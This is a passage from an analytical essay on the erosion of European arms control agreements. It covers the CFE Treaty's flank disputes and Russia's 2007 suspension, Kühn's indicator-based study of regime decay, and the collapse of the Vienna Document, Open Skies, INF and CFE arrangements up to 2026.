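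The other parties responded by changing the rule. At a review conference in May 1996, they took four Russian areas (Pskov, Volgograd, Rostov and Astrakhan) out of the flank zone, which allowed Russia to meet the original ceilings in the smaller zone. They also gave Russia three more years, until 31 May 1999. Across the border areas, Russia had to remove only 97 tanks (about 5%), 697 armoured vehicles and 22 artillery pieces (about 1%).

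Ukraine, which also had territory in the zone, declared in a statement attached to the conference's final document that the deal did not affect its rights under the Tashkent agreement (Overheid.nl, *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation*, 1997). The US president sent the deal to the Senate in April 1997 (U.S. Senate, *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty*, 1997), and it entered into force the following month.

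There is a good case that this was a healthy adjustment. Russia complained openly before breaking the limit, negotiated a remedy, and kept admitting inspectors. All parties still agreed that flank forces should have a ceiling. In June 1998 the US government reported that Russia and four other former Soviet states were still not fully in compliance, but it called the problems militarily insignificant.

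However, this was also a serious, lasting breach by a major member, the kind Zacher thought would weaken a regime. Russia may have learned that a large enough breach leads to a looser limit. A few months after the new deadline passed, Russia began a second war in Chechnya and again sent more equipment to the North Caucasus than it was allowed. The 1996 deal therefore quieted the dispute for only a few years, though it probably kept Russia in the treaty while the parties negotiated a replacement.

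### NATO enlargement and the adapted treaty

In March 1999 the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO. Under the 1990 treaty they still belonged to the eastern group, so they officially had to coordinate their weapon limits with Russia. Russia was also concerned that the western group's 20,000-tank ceiling did not cover the new members' tanks. Even at the reduced levels they later promised, the three countries could have 3,082 tanks in total, which would put the enlarged alliance as much as 15% over the old bloc ceiling. The 15% figure is based on the number of tanks the states were allowed to have, and NATO countries did not use their full allowance.

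Russia first proposed keeping a collective cap on NATO while everyone else had only national limits, but it did not get this. The parties negotiated an adapted treaty and signed it at an OSCE summit in Istanbul in November 1999. Each state would have a national ceiling on its own weapons and a territorial ceiling on all the weapons in its country, including those of its allies. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CFE Treaty Amended Against Background of War in Chechnya* (1999) reprints the US government's summary of the treaty. States would supply more information and accept more inspections, and the requirement for a host country's consent would be stronger. Special limits on the flanks would remain. Other European states could join if all 30 parties approved.

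Russia got a set of smaller assurances in exchange for enlargement. In 1997 NATO told Russia that in the foreseeable security environment it would rely on reinforcements rather than permanently station substantial additional combat forces. The adapted treaty also let Russia keep far more equipment in the Caucasus than the original had, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington. Four central European countries promised to lower their ceilings, in statements annexed to the OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999), a political document that the parties adopted when they signed the adapted treaty.

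These promises had conditions. The Czech Republic and Hungary would lower their ceilings only after the "successful and satisfactory conclusion of the adaptation process". Poland made its cuts conditional on restraint from its neighbours, and it named Russian forces in Kaliningrad and the ceilings in Belarus when it promised not to raise its limits later. Belarus made its promise conditional on restraint near its borders. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia also each reserved the right to host up to 459 extra tanks temporarily. Slovakia had promised a ceiling of 323 tanks, so the extra tanks could more than double the number on its territory.

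So Russia's compensation depended on the adapted treaty entering into force. In December 1999, eight years before Russia stopped applying the existing treaty, the US State Department publicly warned that it "would atrophy" without adaptation. The department was arguing for ratification at the time, so an outsider had some reason to discount the warning.

### The Istanbul commitments

Russia also made promises at Istanbul about its forces in Georgia and Moldova, two former Soviet republics where it had kept troops since 1991. The promises appear in two documents, and the later dispute was partly about which one counted.

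| Russia's undertaking | Deadline | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Cut its heavy weapons in Georgia to 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces | 31 December 2000 | Joint statement with Georgia, annexed to the CFE Final Act |
| Remove heavy weapons from the bases at Vaziani and Gudauta and from repair facilities in Tbilisi | 31 December 2000 | Same |
| Close the bases at Vaziani and Gudauta | 1 July 2001 | Same |
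| Agree with Georgia on the future of the bases at Batumi and Akhalkalaki | During 2000 | Same |
| Withdraw or destroy its heavy weapons in Moldova | End of 2001 | CFE Final Act |
| Withdraw all its forces from Moldova | End of 2002 | OSCE summit declaration, to which the Final Act refers |

Russia met some of these deadlines, including the one for heavy weapons in Moldova. But it kept soldiers there after 2002 to guard old ammunition and patrol the breakaway region of Transdniestria. Georgia disputed whether the base at Gudauta, in breakaway Abkhazia, had closed. The talks about Batumi and Akhalkalaki lasted until 2005.

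NATO states refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept its promises. This was a clear case of issue linkage, but the condition changed over time. On the summit's closing day, President Clinton announced that he would send the treaty to the Senate only once Russia had reduced its forces in the North Caucasus to the new flank levels. He did not mention withdrawal from Georgia or Moldova as a condition, though it later became the main one.

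It is hard to tell whether NATO states were adding a new demand to the original bargain. The Final Act covers both the withdrawals and ratification, so they belonged to one package, but it does not make either a condition of the other. The parties undertook to "move forward expeditiously" with ratification so that the adapted treaty could enter into force as soon as possible. An observer reading the Final Act in 1999 would have seen that it left the order of events open, and could have guessed that each side would wait for the other.

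The linkage also put at risk something both sides wanted, which was to bring new NATO members under the CFE Treaty's limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 without being parties to the treaty, so it did not limit the weapons their allies could station there. Only the adapted treaty would allow them to join. By withholding ratification, NATO states put pressure on Russia over Moldova and Georgia, but they also left open the gap on its border that Russia complained about most.

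### Russia's recovery and the suspension of 2007

Russia and a few other former Soviet states ratified the adapted treaty, Russia in 2004, but no NATO country did. Meanwhile, Russia's economy was recovering. It grew by roughly 7% a year between 2000 and 2007, helped by high oil prices, and Russia could spend more on its armed forces. Outsiders could follow the recovery in published statistics.

The power shift only partly explains Russia's behaviour. Russia had first objected to the flank rule in 1993, when it was getting poorer, so its recovery did not create the grievance. Recovery probably made it easier for Russia to act on a grievance it already had. If so, a rise in a state's relative capability is a stronger warning sign when the state has been complaining for years than when it is content.

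Russia's final steps towards suspending the treaty took less than eight months. President Putin raised the treaty in his annual address to parliament on 26 April 2007. RFE/RL's *Russia Suspends Participation In Key Arms Treaty* (2007) describes the speech as a warning of possible withdrawal, while JURIST's *Russia suspends participation in Europe arms treaty* (2007) calls it an informal suspension because of a NATO build-up. In June Russia set out its demands at an extraordinary conference of the parties. Putin signed the decree suspending the treaty on 13 July, and it took effect on 12 December after 150 days' notice. Russia then stopped providing data and accepting inspections, and no longer considered itself bound by the treaty's limits, though it said it planned no massive build-up.

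Journalists reported at the time that Russia was really reacting to US plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, and JURIST explained the Kremlin's phrase "extraordinary circumstances" this way. But the Russian statement that Ambassador Loshchinin sent to the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked forum in Geneva, does not mention missile defence (*Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*, 2007). It is about NATO enlargement, the flank limits and the missing ratifications. If missile defence was the main motive, the official documents did not show it, and an observer relying on them would have put too much blame on the treaty's own problems.

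The legal scholar Duncan Hollis (2007) noted in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* that the treaty allowed a state to withdraw with 150 days' notice but did not mention suspension. Russia may have chosen suspension to show displeasure without destroying the treaty. Hollis also suggested that the choice may have reflected Russian law, which let the president suspend a treaty on his own authority but not terminate it. Either way, Russia stopped fulfilling its main obligations without giving notice of withdrawal, the formal sign outsiders might have been waiting for.

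The response to Russia's suspension was restrained. NATO was "deeply disappointed", according to RFE/RL's *NATO 'Disappointed' At Russian Withdrawal From CFE Treaty* (2007). The leaders of the U.S. Helsinki Commission, a government body that monitors OSCE commitments, rejected Russia's claim of extraordinary circumstances. But Hollis noted that ten days after the decree, no party had openly challenged Russia's right to suspend. The NATO states kept sending Russia their data, and Russia stayed in the Joint Consultative Group.

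### War in Georgia and the failed talks

In August 2008 Russia and Georgia, both parties to the treaty, fought a five-day war. By then CFE inspectors had not been able to visit Russian units for almost eight months, although inspections under the Vienna Document continued. After the war Russia recognised Georgia's breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states and stationed troops in both.

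The war made the old dispute much harder to settle. Before it, NATO states and Russia had mostly argued about when Russia would leave particular bases in Georgia. Now NATO states held that Russia needed Georgia's consent to keep troops in Abkhazia, while Russia held that it needed Abkhazia's. Any text that repeated the rule on host consent would therefore raise the question of where Georgia's borders lay.

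In 2010 the Obama administration tried to restart negotiations with a short framework of principles. According to *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* in Arms Control Today, the talks stalled by mid-2011 because Russia would not accept the principle of host consent or return to compliance with the original treaty. The parties' failure to agree even on a basis for negotiating was a worse sign than the long adaptation talks of the 1990s, which had produced a detailed text.

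On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would no longer send Russia its annual military data or accept Russian inspections. It would continue to apply the treaty to the other parties, keep within the limits and resume full cooperation if Russia did. Overheid.nl's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, part of the official records kept by the Netherlands, lists similar statements made that day by 15 other NATO members. Georgia announced the same step a week later, as Jamestown Foundation's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty* reports. According to the same report, Russia's veto meant that the Joint Consultative Group could discuss Russia's breaches but never deal with them.

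NATO states had supplied data for almost four years without receiving any from Russia. They may have continued because they still valued the regime, or because the data no longer contained anything they minded Russia knowing. Either way, their decision to stop reflected erosion that had already happened and gave no advance warning of Russia's suspension.

### Who broke the bargain?

Russia's case starts from the balance that the CFE Treaty was meant to preserve. In 1990 two equal alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, accepted equal limits. The Warsaw Pact then dissolved, most of its members outside the Soviet Union joined NATO, and Russia still had to obey limits on where it could put tanks inside its own country. Russia nevertheless stayed in the treaty, negotiated a replacement and ratified it. NATO's members had promised to ratify the replacement quickly but never did. In December 2007,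 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) described NATO's conditions for ratification as far-fetched and unconnected with the treaty. Russia had removed its heavy weapons from Moldova, and the small force that remained threatened nobody in NATO. Meanwhile, NATO had expanded to the Baltic states, where no CFE limits applied, and the United States was setting up bases in Bulgaria and Romania.

Western governments argue that Russia's troops in Moldova and Georgia were a treaty matter from the beginning, because the 1990 treaty already prohibited a state from stationing forces in another party's territory without permission. Moldova's constitution also bans foreign forces altogether. NATO enlargement, in their view, broke no rule, since the treaty's preamble recognises every state's right to join an alliance. The other parties had already relaxed the flank limits twice for Russia's benefit. Ratifying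 the adapted treaty while Russia ignored promises it had made at the same summit would have rewarded Russia again and harmed two small countries. NATO states also went on fulfilling their obligations to Russia for nearly four years after it stopped complying.

The two sides still agree on several points. Both accepted that the bloc structure was obsolete. Both agree that Russia ratified the adapted treaty and that NATO members did not, citing the Istanbul commitments. Neither disputes that Russian troops stayed in Moldova after 2002 or that Russia stopped providing data on 12 December 2007. NATO accused Russia of breaking its Istanbul commitments to withdraw forces, while Russia, according to Hollis's summary of its grievances, accused NATO of breaking a commitment made there to ratify early.

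Parts of each account are hard to reconcile with the documents. Russia's claim that the conditions had nothing to do with the treaty is wrong about heavy weapons. In Georgia, Russia accepted limits of 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces, the same numbers that the 1990 treaty allowed as a temporary deployment to one country on the flanks. The claim is more plausible for the soldiers guarding ammunition in Moldova. In December 2007, Russia also demanded an end to the flank limits on its own territory, although the adapted treaty, which it blamed NATO for not ratifying, kept those limits.

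The Final Act weakens the Western account, because in it NATO states promised to move quickly towards ratification and attached no explicit condition. They could reasonably argue that Russia had to keep its side of the package too. But they chose to hold up the whole treaty until the last few disputes were settled, and they had no obvious plan in case Russia preferred to leave.

In November 2011, Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, described the events as a chain: the US step was a response to Russia's suspension, which was a response to the failure to ratify, which was a response to still earlier disputes. This seems right, so a warning system would not have had to settle who was to blame, and both sides' complaints were public.

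The table below lists the main signs by the date when outsiders could first see them. Each lead time runs from that date to 12 December 2007, when Russia stopped applying the treaty. The list benefits from hindsight, and an observer in 1999 would have had to pick these events out from many others.

| Visible by | Date | Sign | What outsiders could see | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | July to December 1991 | Shift in power | The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union dissolve | About 16 years |
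| 2007 | 1993 | Complaint about the terms | Russia asks the other parties to abolish the flank rule | About 14 years |
| 2007 | 1995 | Non-compliance | Russia exceeds the flank limits as they take effect | About 12 years |
| 2007 | March 1999 | Shift in the balance between the groups | Three states from the treaty's eastern group join NATO | Almost 9 years |
| 2007 | November 1999 | Issue linkage | Clinton makes ratification depend on Russian force cuts | 8 years |
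| 2007 | From 2000 | Shift in power | Russia's economy recovers | Up to 8 years |
| 2007 | End of 2002 | Missed deadline | Russian troops remain in Moldova | 5 years |
| 2007 | 2004 | Stalled update | Russia ratifies the adapted treaty, but no NATO state does | About 3 years |
| 2007 | 2004 | Gap in coverage | Four states outside the treaty join NATO | Almost 4 years |
| 2007 | April 2007 | Public threat to leave | Putin's address to parliament | Under 8 months |
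| 2011 | August 2008 | War between members | Russia and Georgia fight | None |
| 2011 | Mid-2011 | Failed negotiations | Talks stall over host consent and compliance | None |
| 2011 | November 2011 | Retaliation | NATO states stop sending Russia data and accepting its inspectors | None |

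## The 2015 count of thirteen indicators

Warning signs are easy to pick out of a treaty's history once the treaty has failed. Kühn took a more systematic approach in his doctoral thesis, submitted to the University of Hamburg in January 2015. He drew up a list of signs from the theories and checked a group of related European agreements against it. A book version followed in 2020. IFSH's *The Rise and Fall of Cooperative Arms Control in Europe*, a notice from the Hamburg peace research institute that helped fund the thesis, says the new conflict between America and Russia "did not come out of the blue".

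### From theories to a checklist

Kühn compared the mechanisms that regime scholars had proposed with his own history of US and Soviet or Russian policy since 1973. He kept those that seemed relevant and reworded several to fit. Hegemonic decline did not fit, because the United States had never been a hegemon over Russia and it was debatable whether American power was declining. He replaced it with "hegemonic practices", meaning that a dominant state uses its strength to get its way. He changed the theory that successful regimes fade as members get used to them into "diminished U.S. interest in cooperation", because the United States was content with the arrangements of the 1990s and Russia was not.

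He ended up with thirteen indicators and looked for them in 36 agreements signed between 1975 and 2014. For each agreement he sorted the main provisions into Krasner's principles, norms, rules and procedures. He then noted which indicators he could see in each of four periods: 1975–1989, 1990–1994, 1995–1999 and 2000–2014. The five editions of the Vienna Document would have distorted the totals, so he merged them with their forerunner, the Stockholm Document of 1986. That left 31 agreements in five groups:

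- 15 on confidence-building, under the OSCE and its predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE)
- 5 on NATO's political and military cooperation with its former opponents
- 4 on conventional arms control, including the CFE Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty
- 4 general declarations by the CSCE and OSCE, such as the principles in the Helsinki Final Act
- 3 on arms control in the Balkans after the Yugoslav wars

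An "occurrence" is one indicator that Kühn recorded against one agreement in one period. For the CFE Treaty in 1990–1994, for example, he recorded three: non-compliance, issue linkage and internal contradictions. If he saw non-compliance with the treaty again in a later period, he counted it as another occurrence.

The table lists all thirteen indicators. The last column comes from a chronology at the end of Kühn's thesis and gives the years in which he thought each indicator appeared.

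| Indicator | Occurrences | First entry in the chronology |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance | 33 | 1993: Russia breaks the CFE flank limits |
| Divergent issue-specific interests | 16 | 1973: the two sides want different things from talks on troop cuts |
| Issue linkage | 12 | 1973: the same talks become tied to the CSCE |
| Russian perception of the inequitable distribution of gains | 11 | 2003: a Russian sense of unfairness takes shape |
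| Regime-internal contradictions | 11 | 1975: conflicting principles in the Helsinki Final Act |
| Negative expectations | 10 | 2003: Russia grows more pessimistic |
| Shifts in relative capabilities | 9 | 1988: Soviet power declines |
| Protracted negotiations | 8 | 1976: the talks on troop cuts drag on |
| Negative spill-over | 6 | 2008: the CFE dispute affects the Vienna Document |
| Diminished U.S. interest in cooperation | 3 | 2001: Washington turns to the War on Terror |
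| Negative adaptation consequences (an update makes matters worse) | 2 | 1997: the US Senate adds 14 amendments to the flank deal |
| Changes in principles and norms | Not counted | 1994, as "norm erosion" |
| Hegemonic practices | Not counted | 1994: Washington discusses enlarging NATO |

The occurrences add up to 121, or 3.9 per agreement. Eight agreements had none, including all three from the Balkans. The NATO group had the highest average, at 7.6 per agreement, followed by the general declarations with 7.5, conventional arms control with 5.7 and confidence-building with 2.0.

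### Why the breaches came late

Non-compliance is by far the most common indicator, but Kühn thought the trouble started earlier. He described Russian non-compliance as "the product of a number of sequential indicators" and reconstructed the sequence roughly as follows.

In the early 1990s the United States and Russia both wanted to cooperate, but the United States wanted to keep and later enlarge NATO, while Russia wanted the CSCE to have the leading role. The Soviet collapse had left the United States so much stronger than Russia that it could go ahead with its plans for NATO. It compensated Russia with other agreements, including an adapted CFE Treaty and a joint council with NATO, which Russia accepted while still feeling cheated. These deals had tied the agreements to one another, so the deadlock over the CFE Treaty spread to the rest. Once Russia's economy recovered after 2000, its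 leaders gradually withdrew from cooperation. Breaches had been increasing since the mid-1990s but rose steeply only in the ten years or so before 2014, with the wars in Georgia and Ukraine.

In the abstract, Kühn (2015) traces the reasons for the decay much further back, to the years when the network of agreements took its full shape, at the same time as NATO's first enlargement. Most people saw those years as a success at the time.

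The details fit this sequence less well. Kühn also recorded non-compliance for 1975–1989, when governments did little about the disarmament they had endorsed at Helsinki and Poland's rulers suppressed the Solidarity movement under martial law. So there were breaches from the beginning, though they increased sharply only late in the sequence. In his chronology, Russia also broke the flank limits ten years before its sense of unfairness took shape, but the grievance should have come first if it helped to cause the breaches.

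The dates are uncertain. Kühn's chronology has the Russian perception of unfairness emerging in 2003, but his coding of the individual agreements already records it for 1990–1994. Depending on which part of the thesis one uses, this sign appeared either four years or at least thirteen years before Russia suspended the CFE Treaty. Kühn admitted that perceptions and expectations develop slowly and are hard to date, and he did not claim exactness. The imprecision is tolerable in a history, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how much warning the sign would have given.

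### What the diplomats said

Kühn used other methods for two of the thirteen indicators. He discussed hegemonic practices in a later chapter that drew on other theories. He looked for changes in principles and norms in speeches rather than the agreements, because governments kept copying the same principles from one document to the next.

He collected 51 opening statements that US and Soviet or Russian delegations made at CSCE and OSCE summits and ministerial meetings between 1990 and 2014. He had already extracted twelve principles and norms from the agreements, each of which came up more than three times and in at least three of the five groups. He noted by hand which of the twelve each speaker mentioned, and marked a mention as contested if the two governments disagreed about it at the time. He did the same for general policy topics.

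The speakers mentioned the twelve principles and norms 122 times, and 29 of those mentions were contested. Both sides often called for the further development of existing measures, which came up 27 times and was never contested. Carrying out existing arms control obligations came up 17 times, and 15 of those mentions were contested. "Indivisible" security, the idea that no state should make itself safer at another's expense, came up 13 times, and 8 of those mentions were contested. Russia used this principle to argue against NATO enlargement, while the United States saw no conflict between the two.

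A government proposed changing the Helsinki principles in only one of the 51 speeches. In that speech, in 1995, the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, suggested that they might need some updating, but nothing came of it. Neither government renounced a principle, but Kühn concluded that the two agreed on the wording of the principles, disagreed about their meaning, and increasingly broke them in practice.

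This method is well suited to early warning because it doesn't require a binding rule, only that governments keep making public speeches about the same subject. The speeches are dated, so an outsider could have coded them year by year.

However, the results would have misled that outsider at an important moment. The number of contested policy topics rose strongly between 2000 and 2008, which would have given several years' warning of the CFE suspension. It then fell until 2011, after Barack Obama became president and tried to "reset" relations with Russia. In those years the CFE Treaty stayed suspended and the talks to rescue it failed. The number jumped again in 2012, when Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency. The speeches seem to have followed the general state of US-Russian relations more closely than the condition of any agreement. Much of the disagreement was about human rights.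 Speakers criticised particular states' records 39 times, and 37 of those mentions were contested, compared with 23 of 28 mentions of the CFE Treaty.

The coding also depended on Kühn's judgement of what was contested. He based this partly on the speeches and partly on his own history of the period, so another researcher could not reproduce his results from the speeches alone. Some speeches were missing, including both countries' statements from 1997.

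In Stockholm in December 1992, Kozyrev read out a statement made up of the most radical demands of Russia's domestic opposition, to show the other governments what threats Russia still faced. Kühn left the entry for this speech blank, which was reasonable because it did not describe Russian policy. But this meant the method had no category for a speech that was literally a warning.

### Problems with the count

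The total of 121 counts a problem once for each agreement Kühn recorded it against, so it does not measure how much damage each indicator did. Russia's second war in Chechnya counts as three occurrences of non-compliance, one under the adapted CFE Treaty and two under agreements between NATO and its partners. Kühn recorded a single contradiction, between indivisible security and each state's sovereign right to join alliances, against the Helsinki Final Act, the Charter of Paris, the CFE Treaty and several others. Each new document that repeated both principles raised the count, even though nothing had got worse.

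Kühn did not treat the numbers as weights either. He considered diminished US interest one of the most important reasons for the decay, although it occurred only three times. He also mistakenly called it the weakest indicator in absolute terms, although his own table shows only two occurrences of negative adaptation consequences. For 1990–1994, his summary gives a total of 18, but the individual entries add up to 19. Neither error affects his argument, but the figures are less exact than they look.

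A more serious problem is that some of the "signs of decay" helped to create the agreements. Kühn counted issue linkage as a sign of decay for the Helsinki Final Act because its negotiation was tied to talks on troop cuts, but by his own account this linkage drove the CSCE. He also counted it for the CFE Treaty, because of a deal that exchanged economic aid for Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe. Such links can hold a regime together, as Keohane argued, so counting them as signs of decay is misleading.

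The coding is also uneven. Kühn counted the wars in the Balkans and Chechnya against the Charter of Paris of 1990 because they violated the principle that states settle disputes peacefully. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contains the same principle, but he found no indicators of decay in 1990–1994 for it or any other agreement from before 1990.

These problems matter more because the totals only roughly separate healthy agreements from failing ones. By 2014 conventional arms control was in the worst state of the five groups, and Kühn judged that it had been deadlocked since 2002. Yet it had a lower average than the general declarations, which he thought were still mainly functioning. The margins of error Kühn gave for these averages overlap, so the order of the top three groups may mean nothing.

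The totals also work poorly as warnings over time. For 1975–1989 he recorded eleven occurrences, all against the two Helsinki documents of 1975. Someone who had applied the checklist in the mid-1980s would have concluded that the regime was very weak. That would have been a false alarm, because governments signed most of the agreements in the study over the following decade.

Kühn wanted to explain a decline that had already happened, not to build such a system, so it was sensible to choose indicators that fitted the case. But his results cannot show how well the list would predict anything, because he knew the outcome and used the same history both to select the indicators and to find them. Two of the indicators, "Diminished U.S. interest" and "Russian perception," name the countries involved and would need rewording before anyone could apply them to an agreement between, say, India and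 Pakistan.

The Balkan agreements are the only group in the study with no signs of decay. Their negotiators borrowed heavily from the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document, which suggests that the design of those two agreements did not cause their decay. But three agreements are a very small sample. Neither Russia nor the United States was a party to the two main Balkan agreements, from 1996, so the two indicators named after those countries could hardly have appeared there. The Balkan agreements also began as part of a peace settlement, under OSCE supervision.

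The part of Kühn's work that holds up is mostly qualitative. His account of how a grievance, a set of linked deals and a shift in power led to non-compliance is plausible and agrees with the documents on the CFE Treaty, but the numbers add little to it.

### Graef's political explanation

Kühn thought that regime theory could describe how a regime decays but not explain why, so he drew on several other theories. In 2022 Alexander Graef, another scholar of European arms control, approached the same problem by asking instead what governments had originally wanted from arms control.

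He was criticizing the classic theory that Thomas Schelling and others developed for nuclear weapons around 1960. According to this theory, the nature of the weapons is a main cause of war. If each side can still retaliate after a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first. Rivals can therefore agree on technical measures that preserve their ability to retaliate, without settling their political quarrels. In this view, the purpose of arms control is military stability, which both sides want.

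Graef argued that this fails to explain what happened to conventional arms control in Europe. Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter war, but they may actually want to use tanks and aircraft, and the results are much harder to predict. The balance of conventional forces in Europe was also tied up with the division of Germany and with American security guarantees. He therefore treated conventional arms control as part of power politics, with a purpose that changed over time:

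1. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, governments mainly sought political and military advantages.
2. From 1986 to 1991, they sought military stability, as the classic theory recommends.
3. After the Soviet Union dissolved, they hoped to transform relations between the former enemies.

Graef thought that governments had gone back to seeking advantages in the decade before he wrote. They were increasingly unwilling to accept limits or share information because an adversary might benefit.

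The talks on troop cuts in Central Europe illustrate his point. They began in 1973 and went on for almost sixteen years without result. Negotiators argued about how to verify the number of Soviet troops, but the underlying obstacle was that the Warsaw Pact had larger forces and no reason to give them up. The breakthrough came when Mikhail Gorbachev decided he wanted a different relationship with the West and was willing to make the larger cuts.

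This would explain the false alarm in Kühn's figures. In the 1970s and early 1980s, governments were seeking advantages, so slow talks and hard bargaining were to be expected. When Moscow's purpose changed, those signs stopped mattering almost at once. The same sign could mean different things at different times, so an observer would need to know what the governments wanted before interpreting it.

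Graef's argument is hard to turn into a warning sign, however. He illustrated it with history and did not set out to provide full case studies. A government's purpose is also much harder to observe than a missed deadline, so analysts may be tempted to infer it from the outcome. Graef dated the return to seeking advantages to a time after Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty. A change of purpose is probably easiest to see in how governments argue about openness. If a defence ministry that used to defend inspections as good for everyone starts to object that they help an adversary, its purpose may have changed even while it still admits the inspectors.

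## The end of the European agreements, 2012 to 2026

Kühn submitted his thesis in January 2015, when the CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START were all still formally in force. By February 2026 none of them worked between Russia and NATO or the United States. The years after the thesis are a fairer test of his warning signs than the history he took them from, though some of the trouble had started before he wrote.

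### The Vienna Document

The 2011 edition of the Vienna Document changed little of substance, and its thresholds for announcing exercises still suited the large armies of the Cold War. The OSCE states agreed four small additions in 2012 and 2013 and then stopped. From 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, Russia and Belarus withdrew all their earlier reform proposals. In November 2016, and again in November 2021, Russia refused to have the document reissued. It argued that NATO's policy of deterrence and its larger presence in the Baltic states left no basis for negotiation. This was the kind of issue linkage that worried Müller, because Russia made updating the rules on openness depend on where NATO put its troops.

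Other governments kept trying, and in October 2019 Germany presented a package of reforms that 33 states came to sponsor. It would have lowered the thresholds for announcing and observing exercises and allowed more inspections, which would have helped Russia more than most. But it left out several older Russian requests, such as information on naval forces and notice of multinational troop movements, which would have revealed more about NATO and American forces. Each side mainly wanted the other to be more open, and the consensus rule let either side block the other's proposals.

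The existing rules require no advance notice of an exercise if the troops themselves get none. Russia used this exception for many large exercises from 2013, and by 2020 Western forces were also exercising near borders at short notice more often. Exercises without notice can be legal, so counting breaches would have missed the change. The share of large exercises held without notice would have been a better measure.

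Inspections continued for a surprisingly long time. By October 2014, several months into the war in eastern Ukraine, foreign teams had carried out 19 checks in Ukraine and five in Russia. In April 2021, when Russian troops gathered near the Ukrainian border, Ukraine used the procedure for unusual military activity, and Russia stayed away from the meeting that followed. Yet Russian officers inspected Latvian forces that November and December. In January 2022, Russia refused to let Latvian inspectors into the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, citing the pandemic.

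A statement to the OSCE by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026), describes the last weeks before the invasion. On 26 January 2022 Russia told the other states that its joint exercise with Belarus was below the size that required notice. On 2 February it called talk of an invasion "hysteria". Ukraine formally asked for an explanation on 11 February, got no answer within the 48 hours allowed, and called a meeting for 15 February, which Russia did not attend. Russia invaded nine days later. The procedure gave warning, since every OSCE government knew that Russia would not explain what its troops were doing, but it gave the others no way to make Russia answer.

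Russia's refusal to exchange data was even less useful as a warning, because the public learned of it only a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Russia first confirmed publicly in March 2023 that it no longer supplied its annual report. Graef dates Russia's notice to the other governments to January 2022, which may be a mistake for 2023.

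### Open Skies

The dispute over the Open Skies Treaty was about two small parts of Russia's airspace. Russia barred flights within 10 kilometres of its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty bars flights within that distance of the border with any state that is not a party. Georgia was a party, so the rule applied only if the two regions were independent of it, as Russia claimed. From 2014 Russia also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The United States considered both limits violations, but flights over the rest of Russia continued.

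European governments shared these concerns but wanted to settle them through diplomacy. The United States instead gave notice in May 2020 and left that November. The State Department also suggested that Russia might be using the flights to choose targets for precision weapons. Such an objection can reveal a change of purpose, but this one came with the decision to leave, so it gave very little warning.

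Russia then asked the remaining members for guarantees, including a promise not to pass images to the United States. They rejected its demands as unreasonable, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty still exists among the other members, but it no longer covers the United States and Russia, whose forces mattered most.

### The INF Treaty

Russia had complained about the INF Treaty years before it was publicly accused of a breach. In February 2007 President Putin objected that the treaty banned Russia and the United States from having missiles that several other countries were free to build. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had violated the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The most serious was that American missile defence launchers in Romania, and later Poland, could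 also fire cruise missiles.

Neither side could settle the argument by inspection, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, ten years after the parties destroyed the last of their 2,692 missiles. The United States also kept most of its evidence secret. Outsiders in 2014 could see that the two governments were accusing each other, but they had little means of judging who was right.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. His government cited a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty, and also China, which was not a party and was building up its forces in the Pacific. The United States and Russia both suspended the treaty in February 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

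Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not done so first. NATO gave this promise little weight because it believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia dropped the promise on 4 August 2025, citing American deployments. Any restraint in the six years between resembled the restraint Jervis saw in the Korean War, which lasted only while it suited both sides. Neither country was obliged to continue it, so either could stop without breaching an agreement or giving notice.

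### The CFE Treaty

By 2012 the CFE Treaty had largely stopped operating between Russia and NATO, but Russia kept attending the treaty's Joint Consultative Group until March 2015. Its departure therefore changed little in practice.

Russia did not formally leave for another eight years. Putin started the withdrawal process in parliament on 10 May 2023, and both houses had approved it by 24 May. Russia sent the required 150 days' notice on 9 June and left on 7 November. It gave three reasons in the notice: NATO had admitted new members without any change to the treaty's two groups, NATO states had not ratified the adapted treaty, and they had transferred conventional arms, presumably to Ukraine. The first two had been public for about twenty years. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, also pointed to Finland, which had joined NATO only that April.

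NATO announced on the same day that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". Poland did so immediately, the United States after 30 days and Germany after 150. Graef found that 19 of the 29 remaining parties had notified the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's records, by the end of 2023. Turkey stressed that the treaty's principles were still needed, while Poland said it might withdraw altogether. Several NATO members planned to go on inspecting each other to maintain their experts' skills.

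The treaty had also broken down between some states that had still been cooperating. Poland stopped applying the treaty to Belarus in March 2023 because Belarus supported Russia's war, and Belarus responded in October by suspending it towards Poland and the Czech Republic.

### New START and the fixed date

New START differs from the other four because its end date was public. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021, but the parties extended it by five years, using the only extension it permitted. Its limits would then lapse on 5 February 2026 unless the two governments agreed on something new.

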